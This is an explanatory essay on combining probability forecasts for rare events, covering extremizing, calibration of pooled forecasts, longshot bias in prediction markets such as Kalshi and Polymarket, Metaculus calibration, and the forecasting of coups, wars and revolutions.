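The base rate of 2% has a logit of −3.89 and the pooled forecast of 9.3% has a logit of −2.28, a difference of 1.61. With an extremizing factor of d = 3, the adjusted logit is −3.89 + 3 × 1.61 = 0.94, which is a probability of 72%, the correct answer.

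The correction works because each forecast already includes the base rate. Adding the three logits counts it three times, so the correction subtracts it twice. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) derive this correction for a broad family of models and define extremizing as moving away from the base rate. In their example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. They note that earlier extremizing methods either assume a base rate of one half or leave it out.

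The choice of reference point also changes the result for the ten forecasters. With a base rate of 2% and d = 1.5, the mean of 3.9% rises to 5.4% because it is above the base rate, while the median of 1% falls to 0.7%.

The 72% figure depends on the signs being independent, meaning that once we know whether a coup is coming, learning one sign doesn't help us predict the others. The analysts must also be calibrated, start from the same base rate, and not have already adjusted for each other's views. Forecasters who can see the crowd's number on a website may have made that adjustment, and extremizing would then count the same evidence twice.

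If all three analysts read the same report about the purge, there is only one sign, and the right forecast is 9.3%. Using d = 3 would then give 72%, a false alarm. If two of them share a sign and the third has a separate one, the right forecast is 34%.

We may not be able to tell from the forecasts alone which case we are in. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. Two people have each seen one flip come up heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the pooled forecast should be 2/3, and if they saw different flips, it should be 3/4. No formula that uses only the two forecasts can be right in both cases. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) uses the same coin to argue for extremizing, since people who have each raised their forecasts on partial evidence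 would usually raise them further if they had all of it.

When forecasters share evidence, their average can even be too extreme. Lichtendahl and colleagues consider two experts forecasting whether a borrower will default, both of whom start by treating every default rate as equally likely. Each has seen the outcomes of two past loans, one of which both have seen. One expert saw two defaults and forecasts 75%, while the other saw one default and one repayment and forecasts 50%. Their average is 62.5%, but the three loans together contain two defaults and one repayment, which implies 60%. The average is too high because it counts the shared default twice.

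Between full overlap and none, the right factor shrinks quickly. In one of Lichtendahl and colleagues' models, with equally good forecasters, the weights on the individual forecasts add up to

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where k is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their evidence. Linked questions lose their value as evidence by the same arithmetic. With three forecasters the total is 3 if ρ = 0, 1.5 if ρ = 0.5 and 1 if ρ = 1. The total can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, so if ρ = 0.5 even a thousand forecasters justify a factor below 2. (The model uses a scale slightly different from the logit, so this gives only a rough idea of d.) Crowds that read the same newspapers may need very little extremizing, even if they are large.

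### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Three warnings in one year are rare, so we also need to know how pooling performs in the other years. An analyst who looks for a sign and doesn't find it should lower the forecast from 2% to 1.1%. The table covers every combination, still assuming the three signs are independent.

| Analysts who see a sign | Share of years | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | How often a coup follows |
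|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| One | 24.6% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Two | 3.4% | 6.5% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 22% |
| Three | 0.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 72% |
| All years | 100% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

Every analyst is perfectly calibrated, but none of the pooled forecasts is. The mean forecast is too high when there are few signs and far too low when there are several. Half of all coups happen in the 3.7% of years with two or three signs, and in those years the mean forecast never exceeds 9.3%.

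Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, provided that more than one of them gets some weight. This happens because averaging keeps the forecasts' connection with the outcome but reduces the variation. When a calibrated analyst's forecast is one percentage point higher, the event is one point more frequent. The mean of several analysts' forecasts moves less than each forecast does, so a one-point rise in the mean corresponds to a rise of more than one point in frequency. In the coup example, a straight line fitted to the outcomes rises by 2.8 points for every point in the mean.

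Such a pool is underconfident, meaning that its probabilities are too close to the base rate. It understates the difference between dangerous years and quiet ones, but the mean of calibrated forecasts does not underpredict overall. In this example it averages 2.0%, which is the rate at which coups happen. The median and the geometric mean of odds do underpredict overall here, at 1.4% and 1.6%, because both give less weight than the mean does to one high forecast among low ones.

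The underconfidence is easy to miss in a forecasting record. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that for a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score, it equals twice the forecasters' average disagreement. If the mean's probabilities in the coup example were right, its Brier score would average 0.0194. It actually averages 0.0186, because the outcomes are more predictable than the mean implies. The gap is only 0.0008, even though the mean can be 9.3% when the true probability is 72%. Krüger's formula also holds only on average over many questions. The analysts who each saw a sign agree perfectly, so low disagreement on one question doesn't prove that the pooled forecast is right.

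Comparing forecasts one by one can also mislead. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), which measures extremizing from 50%, shows that a small push away from that point is more likely to improve a pooled forecast than to harm it. This may not be reassuring for rare events. In the coup example, a slight push away from 50% would improve the mean in 96% of years, when at most one sign appears, but worsen it in the years that contain half the coups.

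The theorem assumes that the individual forecasters are calibrated, and real ones often aren't. Suppose each sign really multiplies the odds by only 1.7, but all three analysts treat it as 5. Together, the three signs justify multiplying the odds by about 5 (1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7), so the pooled 9.3% is about right in the year when all three appear. Averaging can therefore cancel the overconfidence of individuals. Whether a real crowd's average is not extreme enough depends on how much its members overreact and how much their evidence overlaps, and the theorem doesn't determine either.

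### Pooling whole distributions

Forecasters of a quantity such as next year's inflation may each assign probabilities to a range of outcomes. Suppose one forecaster expects 0 and another expects 4, and each uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. We want to know the chance of an outcome above 5.

Probability averaging takes the mean of the chances the two forecasters give each outcome. The one who expects 4 gives 15.9% to outcomes above 5, and the one who expects 0 gives them almost no chance, so the pooled chance is 7.9%. Quantile averaging instead takes the mean of the forecasters' values at each percentile. Their 95th percentiles, for example, are 1.64 and 5.64, which average to 3.64. Doing this for every percentile gives a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, which puts only 0.13% above 5. The two pooled chances differ by a factor of about 60,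 although both methods use the same forecasters and give the same mean.

Quantile averaging also moves probability to outcomes that neither forecaster considered likely. It puts 68% between 1 and 3, a range to which each forecaster gave about 16%. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, explain that quantile averaging keeps the shape of the forecasts. Averaging the quantiles of two normal distributions gives another normal distribution, whereas averaging their probabilities can give one with two humps.

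Quantile averaging thins the tails even when both forecasters expect the same value. Suppose both expect 0, but one forecast has a standard deviation of 1 and the other has a standard deviation of 3. Their quantile average has a standard deviation of 2.

| Chance of an outcome | Averaging probabilities | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| above 6 | 1.1% | 0.13% |
| above 9 | 0.07% | 0.0003% |

The chance of an outcome above 6 is 8 times higher under probability averaging than under quantile averaging, and the chance of one above 9 is about 200 times higher. The less certain forecaster expects one outcome in a thousand to be above 9.3, and the more certain one puts that point at 3.1, so the quantile average puts it at 6.2. Fakoor and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of forecasts that includes normal ones, the chance of an outcome under quantile averaging shrinks toward zero relative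 to the less certain forecaster's chance as the outcome gets more extreme. Under probability averaging, it stays a fixed fraction of that forecaster's chance, here one half.

Taking the median can remove almost all of a tail's probability. If a third forecaster joins the original pair and also expects 0, the median of the three distributions is the one centred on 0, and the chance of an outcome above 5 is less than one in a million. Averaging the three probabilities gives 5.3%.

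If individual forecasters are calibrated, averaging their probabilities produces ranges that are too wide, as Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. The outcome is equally likely to land at any percentile of a calibrated forecast. Its percentile in the pooled forecast is the average of its percentiles in the individual ones, and averages bunch towards the middle. Outcomes therefore land near the edges of the pooled range less often than they should, so this kind of pooling gives extreme outcomes too much probability overall, whereas critics say consensus gives them too little. Krüger shows that quantile averages of such forecasts are less underconfident by a common measure, but still not calibrated.

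But forecasters' own ranges are often too narrow, and Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this helps explain why averaging probabilities works well in practice. Disagreement can be a sign of this. If the forecasts of 0 and 4 were two measurements with independent errors of standard deviation 1, they would be at least that far apart only about once in 200 cases. More likely, at least one forecaster is too sure, perhaps because of a wrong model of the situation. If exactly one has the right model and we can't tell which, the average of the probabilities, 7.9%, is the right answer.

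Taylor and Meng report mixed evidence from practice. Quantile averaging did better on surveys of professional economic forecasters, studies of electricity prices disagreed, and the two methods did equally well on wave heights. In various studies of expert judgement, the risk analyst Roger Cooke and others found averaging probabilities noticeably more accurate and warned that quantile averages were too narrow. Taylor and Meng propose an intermediate method that can be tuned on past data. However, past data contain few trend breaks, so tuning on them gives little information about the far tails.

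### Experiments on crowds facing breaks

Few people have directly tested how crowds forecast a series that suddenly jumps. Weichselbaumer (2025) tested this online for a master's thesis in Vienna, *Wisdom of crowds and forecasting time series subject to structural breaks*, with 71 people and 12 artificial series whose values lay between 0 and 200. Six series had one break, four had two, and two had only a smooth change of direction. At each break the value jumped up or down by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

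Participants saw ten values on a graph and forecast the next five, then saw the true values and forecast another five. Some series had a third round of five forecasts. Participants knew that breaks might occur but had no context for the series. On every series, the crowd's forecast had a smaller average error than at least 59% of the individuals' forecasts. But at the first break, the crowd's average error was about 80 points, compared with about 25 on the rising trends at the start. In about half the series, the crowd expected a change at the right moment but in the wrong direction. When it got the direction right, it underestimated the jump, and it missed one break entirely.

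The dampening is weak evidence against crowds, because nothing in the earlier values showed which way a jump would go. If a jump up and a jump down are about equally likely, a forecast in between is reasonable for both individuals and the group. The timing may have been easier to guess, since every break came at the start of a new block of five. Crowd size made hardly any difference. For upward first breaks, randomly chosen groups of three, five or nine had an average error of 80.4, compared with 80.7 for the full group of 71.

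Weichselbaumer also describes a 2009 experiment by Becker and others, in which 120 students forecast series with one or two breaks. The students were not warned about the breaks and earned more for more accurate forecasts. The average of their forecasts had a smaller error than the forecasts of 109 of the students. It also got the dates of breaks right in series where individuals struggled. Half of the students predicted three breaks in series that had only two. Averaging seems to have removed false alarms that differed from person to person.

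Averaging can't remove a mistake that most people share. In a 1993 study by O'Connor and others, 17 students tended to treat a break in a series as noise and expected the series to return to its old level. In 2018, Durbach and Montibeller tested 96 students on series with sudden falls, telling them to imagine share prices. Only 10% of the forecasts made after a fall were as low as the level the series had fallen to. Both studies measured individuals, but averaging their forecasts would have produced the same error, because most of them erred in the same direction.

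None of the four experiments had people estimate the probability of a break, so they can't show whether crowds underestimate it. The experiments do suggest that crowds will underestimate how long a new level will last, at least when people see only a graph.

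## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Prediction markets have settled hundreds of thousands of contracts, many of which traded at a few cents, so researchers can group them by price and check how often each group paid out. In most analyses, cheap contracts paid out less often than their prices implied, the opposite of what critics of crowd forecasts would expect.

### From a price to a probability

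People expect to profit by buying a contract if they think the event is more likely than the price implies, and by betting against it if they think the event is less likely. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, which is not necessarily the average opinion.

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a 2006 model by the economist Charles Manski in which everyone stakes all their money on the side they prefer. If the traders are equally rich, a price of 5 cents means that 5% of them think the event's chance is above 5%. The average belief could then be as low as 0.25%, if those traders put the chance just above 5% and the rest consider the event impossible, or as high as 9.75%, if those traders are certain of the event and the rest put it just under 5%. Under other assumptions about how much people stake, the price equals the average belief.

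A market also has two prices at any moment. On 7 May 2025, people on Kalshi could pay 32 cents to bet that US prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April, or 72 cents to bet that they hadn't. Paying 72 cents for "No" is the same as selling "Yes" at 28 cents, so the market's probability was between 28% and 32%. A gap of 4 cents hardly matters there, but prices of 1 and 3 cents leave the probability uncertain by a factor of three. Kalshi's prices were also whole cents from 1 to 99, so an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance could not trade below ten times its true probability.

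Prediction markets can overprice unlikely events because traders' money is locked up until the contract settles. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year, and people can earn 4% elsewhere. A "No" contract will be worth 99 cents on average in a year, so an investor should pay at most 99 ÷ 1.04 = 95.2 cents for it today. The price of "Yes" can therefore stay as high as 4.8 cents because no one has an incentive to push it down. With a week to go, the same calculation gives about 1.1 cents. This fits a 2013 study of the earlier market InTrade, summarised by Bürgi and colleagues, which found that unlikely outcomes were overpriced well before closing but not shortly before it.

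Fees have a similar but smaller effect. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged people who accepted an offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price. Betting against an event priced at 5 cents therefore cost 95 cents plus a fee of about a third of a cent, and was profitable on average only if the event's true chance was below about 4.7%.

Economists call the overpricing of unlikely outcomes the longshot bias, and have seen it at racetracks since the 1940s. One explanation is that people overestimate small chances, and another is that they know the odds but enjoy a small chance of a big win. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) found that in Kalshi's sports markets, bets that several separate games would all go a certain way cost more than the individual prices multiplied together, and the excess grew with each added game. A taste for long odds might explain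 this pattern.

### What cheap contracts on Kalshi returned

Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They took the last price before each contract closed and, if people had traded it earlier, the prices at 24-hour intervals going back ten days. Counting both sides of every trade gives 313,972 prices, about a third of them 10 cents or less.

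Someone who had put the same amount into every contract priced at 10 cents or less would have lost over 60% of the money after fees. Contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit.

The errors in the probabilities are smaller than the percentage losses. Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time. Its buyers lose an average of 40% before fees, although the price is only 2 percentage points too high. A straight line they fitted to all the "Yes" contracts implies that a 5-cent contract wins about 3.4% of the time and a 10-cent contract about 8.6%. For political contracts alone, the estimate for a 5-cent contract is 3.2%.

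The bias appeared in every topic, in busy and quiet markets, and on each of the last ten days. Lost interest on locked-up money can't explain it, because ten days' interest is tiny. The fee can't either, because the overpricing was several times larger than the fee would allow. But the bias was much weaker for "Yes" contracts that stood alone, such as whether the government will shut down this year. Stand-alone contracts priced at 5 cents won about 4.6% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 5%. Where the contracts covered rival outcomes, such as the nominees for an Oscar, 5-cent contracts won 3.2% of the time. Most questions about coups, wars and epidemics stand alone, so the headline loss of 60% probably overstates the longshot bias in their prices.

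### Why the Polymarket result changes sign

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if held until the outcome was known. Polymarket groups related contracts into events, such as "Presidential Election Winner 2024", which contained a separate contract for each candidate. For purchases below 10 cents, the result depends on what gets equal weight.

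| What gets equal weight | Return | 95% interval | Payout frequency minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | −0.23 points |
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.24 points |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.20 points |

(The last column of the first row weights each contract unit bought equally, since it measures probabilities and not money.)

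Grouping contracts by event can reverse the sign of the average return. Suppose an election has 30 minor candidates whose contracts cost 1 cent each, and all of them lose. Suppose also that 30 unrelated questions are priced at 5 cents each, and two of those events happen. The minor candidates return −100%. The unrelated questions return +33% on average, because each of the two winners pays 20 times its price. The average return is −33% over the 60 contracts but +29% over the 31 events, because the election counts once instead of 30 times.

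The pattern was similar on Polymarket. Giving each event equal weight raised the return by 10.3 percentage points, because events with many contracts tended to have worse returns on cheap ones, though returns did not fall steadily as the number of contracts rose. How the researchers weighted contracts within an event made almost no difference. Weighting events by the money spent on cheap contracts then lowered the return by 23.4 points, because the events that attracted most of this money did especially badly. The interval for the money-weighted return is wide because a few big events have so much weight that a handful of different outcomes could change the total.

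For forecasting a single rare event such as a coup, the average over events is more relevant than the average over contracts, which would count thirty hopeless candidates in one election separately. But crypto and sports made up 93% of the events on which people traded, and politics under 3%. In politics, cheap contracts lost 16.3% when each contract had equal weight and 46.2% when each dollar did, and both intervals exclude zero. In sports, they earned a profit by both measures, though neither profit was clearly different from zero. The 4.1% gain is therefore no evidence that political long shots are too cheap.

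The last column of the table shows that, when each contract has equal weight, cheap contracts paid out slightly more often than their prices implied but still lost money. This can happen because a return is the error divided by the price, which magnifies errors at the lowest prices. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and never wins, while another costs 9 cents and wins 11% of the time. The errors are −1 and +2 percentage points, which average +0.5, but the returns are −100% and +22%, which average −39%.

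Buyers paid an average of 1.17 cents for each cheap contract and lost 19.3%, so the events happened about 0.94% of the time rather than 1.17%. That difference matters a lot to a gambler, but it would seldom change a decision about whether to prepare for a war.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also tested the usual explanations for the bias, and none of the simple ones explained it. Cheap contracts lost money even in markets without fees. The tenth of accounts with the strongest habit of buying cheap contracts made 27% of the following month's cheap purchases and lost 22.0% on them, compared with 20.3% for everyone else. Even the most experienced accounts lost 21.6%. How people bought mattered more. With each contract weighted equally, buyers who accepted a seller's price lost 31%, while those who posted an offer and waited lost 3.5%. This suggests that people using a market as a forecast should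 look at the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers, since the last trade may just be the price an impatient buyer paid.

### Political prices sit too close to 50%

The largest errors on Polymarket were at mid-range prices. Contracts priced at 35 to 40 cents paid out almost 6 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and contracts at 60 to 65 cents paid out about 7 points more often. Prices were too close to 50%, which corresponds to a recalibration slope above 1.

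Le measured these slopes across 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found the strongest compression in Kalshi's political contracts. Their slope was 1.83 from a month to two days before closing and 1.73 before that. If the intercept is zero, a slope of 1.83 means that a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 83%, a price of 20 cents to 7%, and a price of 10 cents to 1.8%. The intercept often isn't zero, and Le warns that anyone correcting a price must include it. Polymarket's political prices were also compressed, with an average slope of 1.45.

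Large trades account for part of this. Le's main estimates give more weight to trades of more contracts. If each trade counts equally, the political slope between two days and a week before closing falls by 0.54, to about 1.3. The corrected probability for a 10-cent contract is then 5.5% instead of 1.8%, so the size of the correction depends heavily on how trades are weighted. The political contracts were also largely about American elections and the actions of US administrations, and a crowd that is too cautious about a governor's race could still be too confident that a foreign government will survive.

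These slopes are even less useful for the least likely events, because Le's data exclude prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents. Applying the 1.83 slope to a coup priced at 2 cents would cut its probability to 0.08%, and the fit doesn't support such a large correction.

The direction of the bias can also change as an event approaches. *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) examines bets on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Low-priced contracts were slightly overpriced 30 to 48 hours before the day's peak temperature and slightly underpriced 3 to 9 hours before it. Both errors were under one percentage point.

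### Metaculus on unlikely questions

Metaculus rewards forecasters mainly with points, so fees and locked-up money don't affect its forecasts. But it awards the points as soon as the outcome is known, which gives impatient forecasters the incentive described earlier to set their probabilities too high when an event could happen long before the deadline.

In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) compared forecasts of 775 scheduled events, such as elections, with forecasts of 798 unscheduled events that could happen on any day before a deadline. They counted only questions whose deadline had passed, which avoids the selection problem that Lehmann had found earlier. Among 202 of the platform's forecasters, events given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time if they were scheduled and 17.1% of the time if they were unscheduled. Forecasts of unscheduled events were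 too high across the range of probabilities. The difference remained when the researchers balanced the topics and compared forecasts by the same person.

Impatience probably isn't the whole explanation. To report 25% when they believe 17.1%, forecasters would have to value points earned when an event happens about 60% more than points earned at the deadline. That seems like a lot for most questions, so some forecasters may expect too much to happen. Either way, this is the opposite of what we would expect if crowds were too attached to the status quo.

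These are individual forecasts, and the median that Metaculus publishes could behave differently, since a minority's high forecasts have little effect on it. Maheshwari and Goel, in *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?*, looked at the median on 1,793 yes-or-no questions. Where it was around 40%, only about 20% of the events happened, and forecasts below 40% were generally too high. They conclude that people "underpredict" unlikely outcomes, but their own figures show the opposite.

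An older check, Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016), was more favourable. It reported good calibration at low probabilities, though forecasts for likely events were too high. It covered the first 48 questions to resolve and used only the better forecasters. If ten of those questions had been forecast at 2%, we would expect 0.2 events among them, so we can't learn much about rare events from a sample this small.

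### What an average can conceal

On average, these crowds do not price unlikely events too low, and most of the evidence suggests that they price them somewhat too high. But these averages mostly reflect routine questions. Crypto and sports made up 87% of the Polymarket contracts bought for under 10 cents. In Bürgi and colleagues' Kalshi sample, the most common contract was open for a single day, and typical questions were about the next day's temperature in a city or the most downloaded app.

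A crowd could badly underestimate major shocks and still pass calibration tests. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade at 2 cents. Of these, 9,900 cover routine events with a true chance of 1.9%, and 100 cover wars, crashes and epidemics with a true chance of 8%. About 196 of the events, or 1.96%, will happen, so the market will look almost perfectly calibrated, with prices slightly too high. Yet the shocks are four times as likely as their prices imply. Detecting this error requires examining the shocks separately, and there are far fewer of them.

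The Metaculus evidence is more relevant here because its mix of questions is closer to the events that worry people. About 15% of the forecasts on unscheduled events concerned geopolitics, 16% the economy and business, and 12% health and pandemics, though a question can have several topics. The overprediction is therefore harder to dismiss as a quirk of sports betting, although most of these questions were about much smaller events than a world war or a pandemic.

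The records are also short. Kalshi opened in 2021 and the Polymarket data begin in November 2022, so neither covers the start of a pandemic like Covid-19 or a financial crash like 2008's. Some groups of questions may show the opposite of the average result, perhaps including the military ones on which so many long-shot bets won.

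## Coups, wars and sudden political collapse

In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) count 45 irregular changes worldwide between March 2001 and March 2014. A change is irregular if a leader takes or loses power against the country's rules, whether through a coup, an armed rebellion or mass protest. Failed coups are not included. The data cover up to 168 countries, or about 27,000 country-months, so the base rate was about 0.17% per country per month, or 2% per year.

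### High on the list, low in probability

In spring 2014 the same researchers gave Thailand a 9% chance of an irregular leadership change between April and September, the fourth highest of 168 countries. The army seized power on 22 May. *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), on the team's blog Predictive Heuristics, counted the forecast as a success, and a reader pointed out that it also gave a 91% chance of nothing happening. Beger answered that 9% was 50 times the base rate, but this compared a six-month forecast with a one-month rate. The six-month base rate was about 1%, so the forecast was about nine times as high.

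If Thailand's risk had stayed constant, the forecast would have implied these probabilities over shorter and longer periods:

| Period | Average country | Thailand, spring 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.17% | 1.6% |
| Six months | 1.0% | 9% |
| One year | 2.0% | 17% |
| Five years | 9.5% | 61% |

A country can be near the top of a good risk ranking and still have a low probability of an irregular leadership change, because these events are rare. At the 2001–2014 rate, the world would have about 1.7 of them in six months. Even if a forecaster knew that all of them would happen in a particular group of 20 countries, the average probability for those countries would be only 8.6%. A forecaster needs some information about timing to justify a 50% probability for one country.

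The team's models separate the two problems by estimating whether a country is at risk at all and, if it is, how likely the event is in each month. The second estimate is much harder. Someone sure that a country would have a coup within ten years, with every month equally likely, could give only a 0.8% chance to next month. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, notes that economists once estimated the timing of the Iraq war from contracts on Saddam Hussein's removal that expired on different dates. If the contract expiring in March costs 20 cents and the one expiring in June costs 50 cents, the prices imply about a 30% chance that the event happens between those dates.

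*When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (Predictive Heuristics, 2015) reports that the team's highest forecast for January to June 2015 was 5.8%, for Burkina Faso. Yemen was not in the top five, but its president resigned that January under pressure from Houthi rebels. Burkina Faso's presidential guard seized power for about a week in September, after the forecast period had ended. Part of the remedy is to forecast more often. According to *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* (Ward and Beger, 2017), the team issued new six-month forecasts every month in 2015, at most two weeks into each period.

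Human crowds also have trouble predicting dates. At the end of April 2025, the crowd on Metaculus' *Will there be a leadership change* (2025) gave a 30% chance that a foreign adversary of the United States would change leaders that year. If the question covered the six governments that US regulations list as adversaries, that is about 6% for each over the remaining eight months. Nicolás Maduro was still in power when the year ended, but US forces captured him three days later, so the crowd's forecast would have looked much better with a slightly later deadline.

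Statistical forecasts also depend on the causes of upheaval staying the same. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and others published a model of political instability that seemed highly accurate. Its strongest warning sign was a partial democracy split into factions. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the period its creators had used to validate it, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings explained only part of this decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict had similar problems, so a correction that worked in one decade may well fail in the next.

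### Why "no change" is hard to beat

Forecasters can also try to predict how deadly a war already under way will become. VIEWS, a research project in Uppsala and Oslo, ran a competition to forecast changes in monthly deaths from armed conflict in Africa, both by country and for squares about 55 kilometres across. The teams had data up to August 2020 and forecast October 2020 to March 2021. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models in this earlier competition scored worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of fighting in places that had been peaceful.

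The result depends partly on how one measures error. Suppose there is a 90% chance that monthly deaths in a country stay the same and a 10% chance that they rise by 100. The average change is then a rise of 10.

| Forecast | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 1,000 |
| Rise of 10 | 18 | 900 |

Absolute error favours forecasts of the median outcome, which is no change in most places, since 87% of the country-months in the VIEWS data have no deaths. Squared error favours forecasts of the average outcome, which reflects the small chance of a disaster. In the competition, the no-change forecast beat every country model on a measure based on absolute error, but the best models beat it on squared error. The jury set aside the absolute measure because a model that forecast almost no change everywhere would have won.

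The organisers also pooled the models, giving more weight to those with better records. The pooled forecast was more accurate than the typical model but less accurate than the best ones, and pooling could not fix mistakes that nearly all the models shared. Most of the country models missed the violence that spread from Mozambique into Tanzania in October 2020, and almost all of them forecast a larger rise in deaths in Ethiopia that month than occurred. The Ethiopian forecasts would have looked like false alarms in October, but war broke out in the Tigray region in November and went on to kill more than 1,300 people in a single month.

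One good model can outperform a pool of models. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes HydraNet, a model that uses only the pattern of past violence. For three types of violence, it was better than VIEWS's pooled 2020 forecasts at ranking the places that would have violence above those that wouldn't. But a good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities. A model that learns only from past violence also has little information about places that have had none, and *Whether Is Not When* cites research by Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh showing that outbreaks in such places are the hardest to forecast.

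For their second competition, Hegre and colleagues asked for whole distributions instead of single numbers. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of 2 deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first warrants emergency planning. Single numbers can also mislead about ongoing wars. VIEWS forecast about 28,300 deaths in Ukraine for 2026 (ReliefWeb, 2025), when the count for 2025 had already reached 59,600. The forecast allows for the war ending, so it may fall between two likelier tolls, one if the war continues and one if it stops. ReliefWeb also says that VIEWS tends to be conservative. The VIEWS forecast for Sudan had more than doubled in a month but was still below the 2025 toll.

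### Why revolutions surprise the people who make them

The economist Timur Kuran argued that some revolutions are bound to be surprises, most famously in his 1991 article on Eastern Europe, *Now Out of Never*. People who hate a repressive government often pretend to support it, because they could lose their job or their freedom for opposing it openly. The danger to each protester falls as the crowd grows, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before they will join. Outsiders can't see these thresholds, and people may not know their own in advance.

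Kuran illustrates this with ten people. In the version here, the two towns differ only in person B:

| Threshold of person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm town | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Town in revolt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

In the calm town, A protests alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters. In the other town, A's protest is enough to bring out B, and the two of them are enough to bring out C. D joins next, then E, and so on until all ten people except J are protesting.

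The towns are almost identical beforehand. Both have one visible protester, and even a perfect secret survey would find average thresholds of 4.7 and 4.6. B's threshold may have dropped from 2 to 1 because of a bad day at work. Economic decline or a weaker police force would lower many thresholds at once and make a revolt more likely, but a forecaster still couldn't tell which small event would start it.

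Suppose B's threshold has a 2% chance of falling in any month. An outsider who understands everything else should then forecast a 2% chance of revolt every month, including the month it happens. Pooling many outsiders' forecasts would not help, and extremizing the result would be a mistake, because none of them has the missing information. If all ten residents honestly reported their thresholds, anyone could work out the result, but fear of the government stops them. An anonymous survey might recover some of this information.

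The argument about hidden preferences doesn't prove that crowds put the chance of revolution too low, since a revolution will sometimes follow a correct forecast of 2%. It also doesn't excuse slow updating. Someone who sees three people protesting in a town where there is normally one has learnt that it isn't the calm town, and should raise their forecast sharply. Hidden preferences don't fully explain the error of the Metaculus forecasters who were slow to react as Bashar al-Assad's government collapsed.

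Kuran's theory is hard to test because nobody can measure the thresholds in advance, so it fits almost any unexpected revolution and almost any long calm. It does explain why revolutions seem obvious afterwards. Once the government has fallen, its hidden opponents can speak freely, and its former supporters have reason to claim that they were opponents too. Historians then find plenty of evidence of discontent that forecasters could not have had.

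### What bond markets expected before wars

Hidden information also makes wars hard to predict, according to the political scientist Erik Gartzke, cited in *Whether Is Not When*. He argues that each government has private information about its strength and a reason to bluff. If both sides agreed on who would win, they could usually settle without fighting.

*Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (Chadefaux, 2017) used government bond yields to test whether investors anticipated wars within and between states from 1816 to 2007. Yields, the returns that lenders receive, rise when lenders fear that a government won't repay. Chadefaux found that investors tended to underestimate the risk before a war and react with surprise right after it began, and that they did not get better at anticipating wars over the period.

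Prices can fall when a war begins even if investors had judged its probability correctly. Ukraine's bonds fell to 22 cents on the dollar in the month after Russia's invasion in February 2022. If a bond is worth 90 cents in peace and 22 after an invasion, and investors correctly put the chance of invasion at 30%, it should trade at about 70 cents. An invasion then brings a fall of 48 cents and peace brings a rise of 20, which average out to zero when weighted by their probabilities. A researcher who looks only at wars that happened will see the falls but not the rises.

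The price can also be wrong because investors misjudge how bad the war would be. A price of 70 cents implies a 30% chance of invasion if investors expect the bond to be worth 22 cents in a war, but about 50% if they expect it to be worth 50 cents. So we can't infer the probability of war from a bond's price without knowing what investors thought the bond would be worth in a war.

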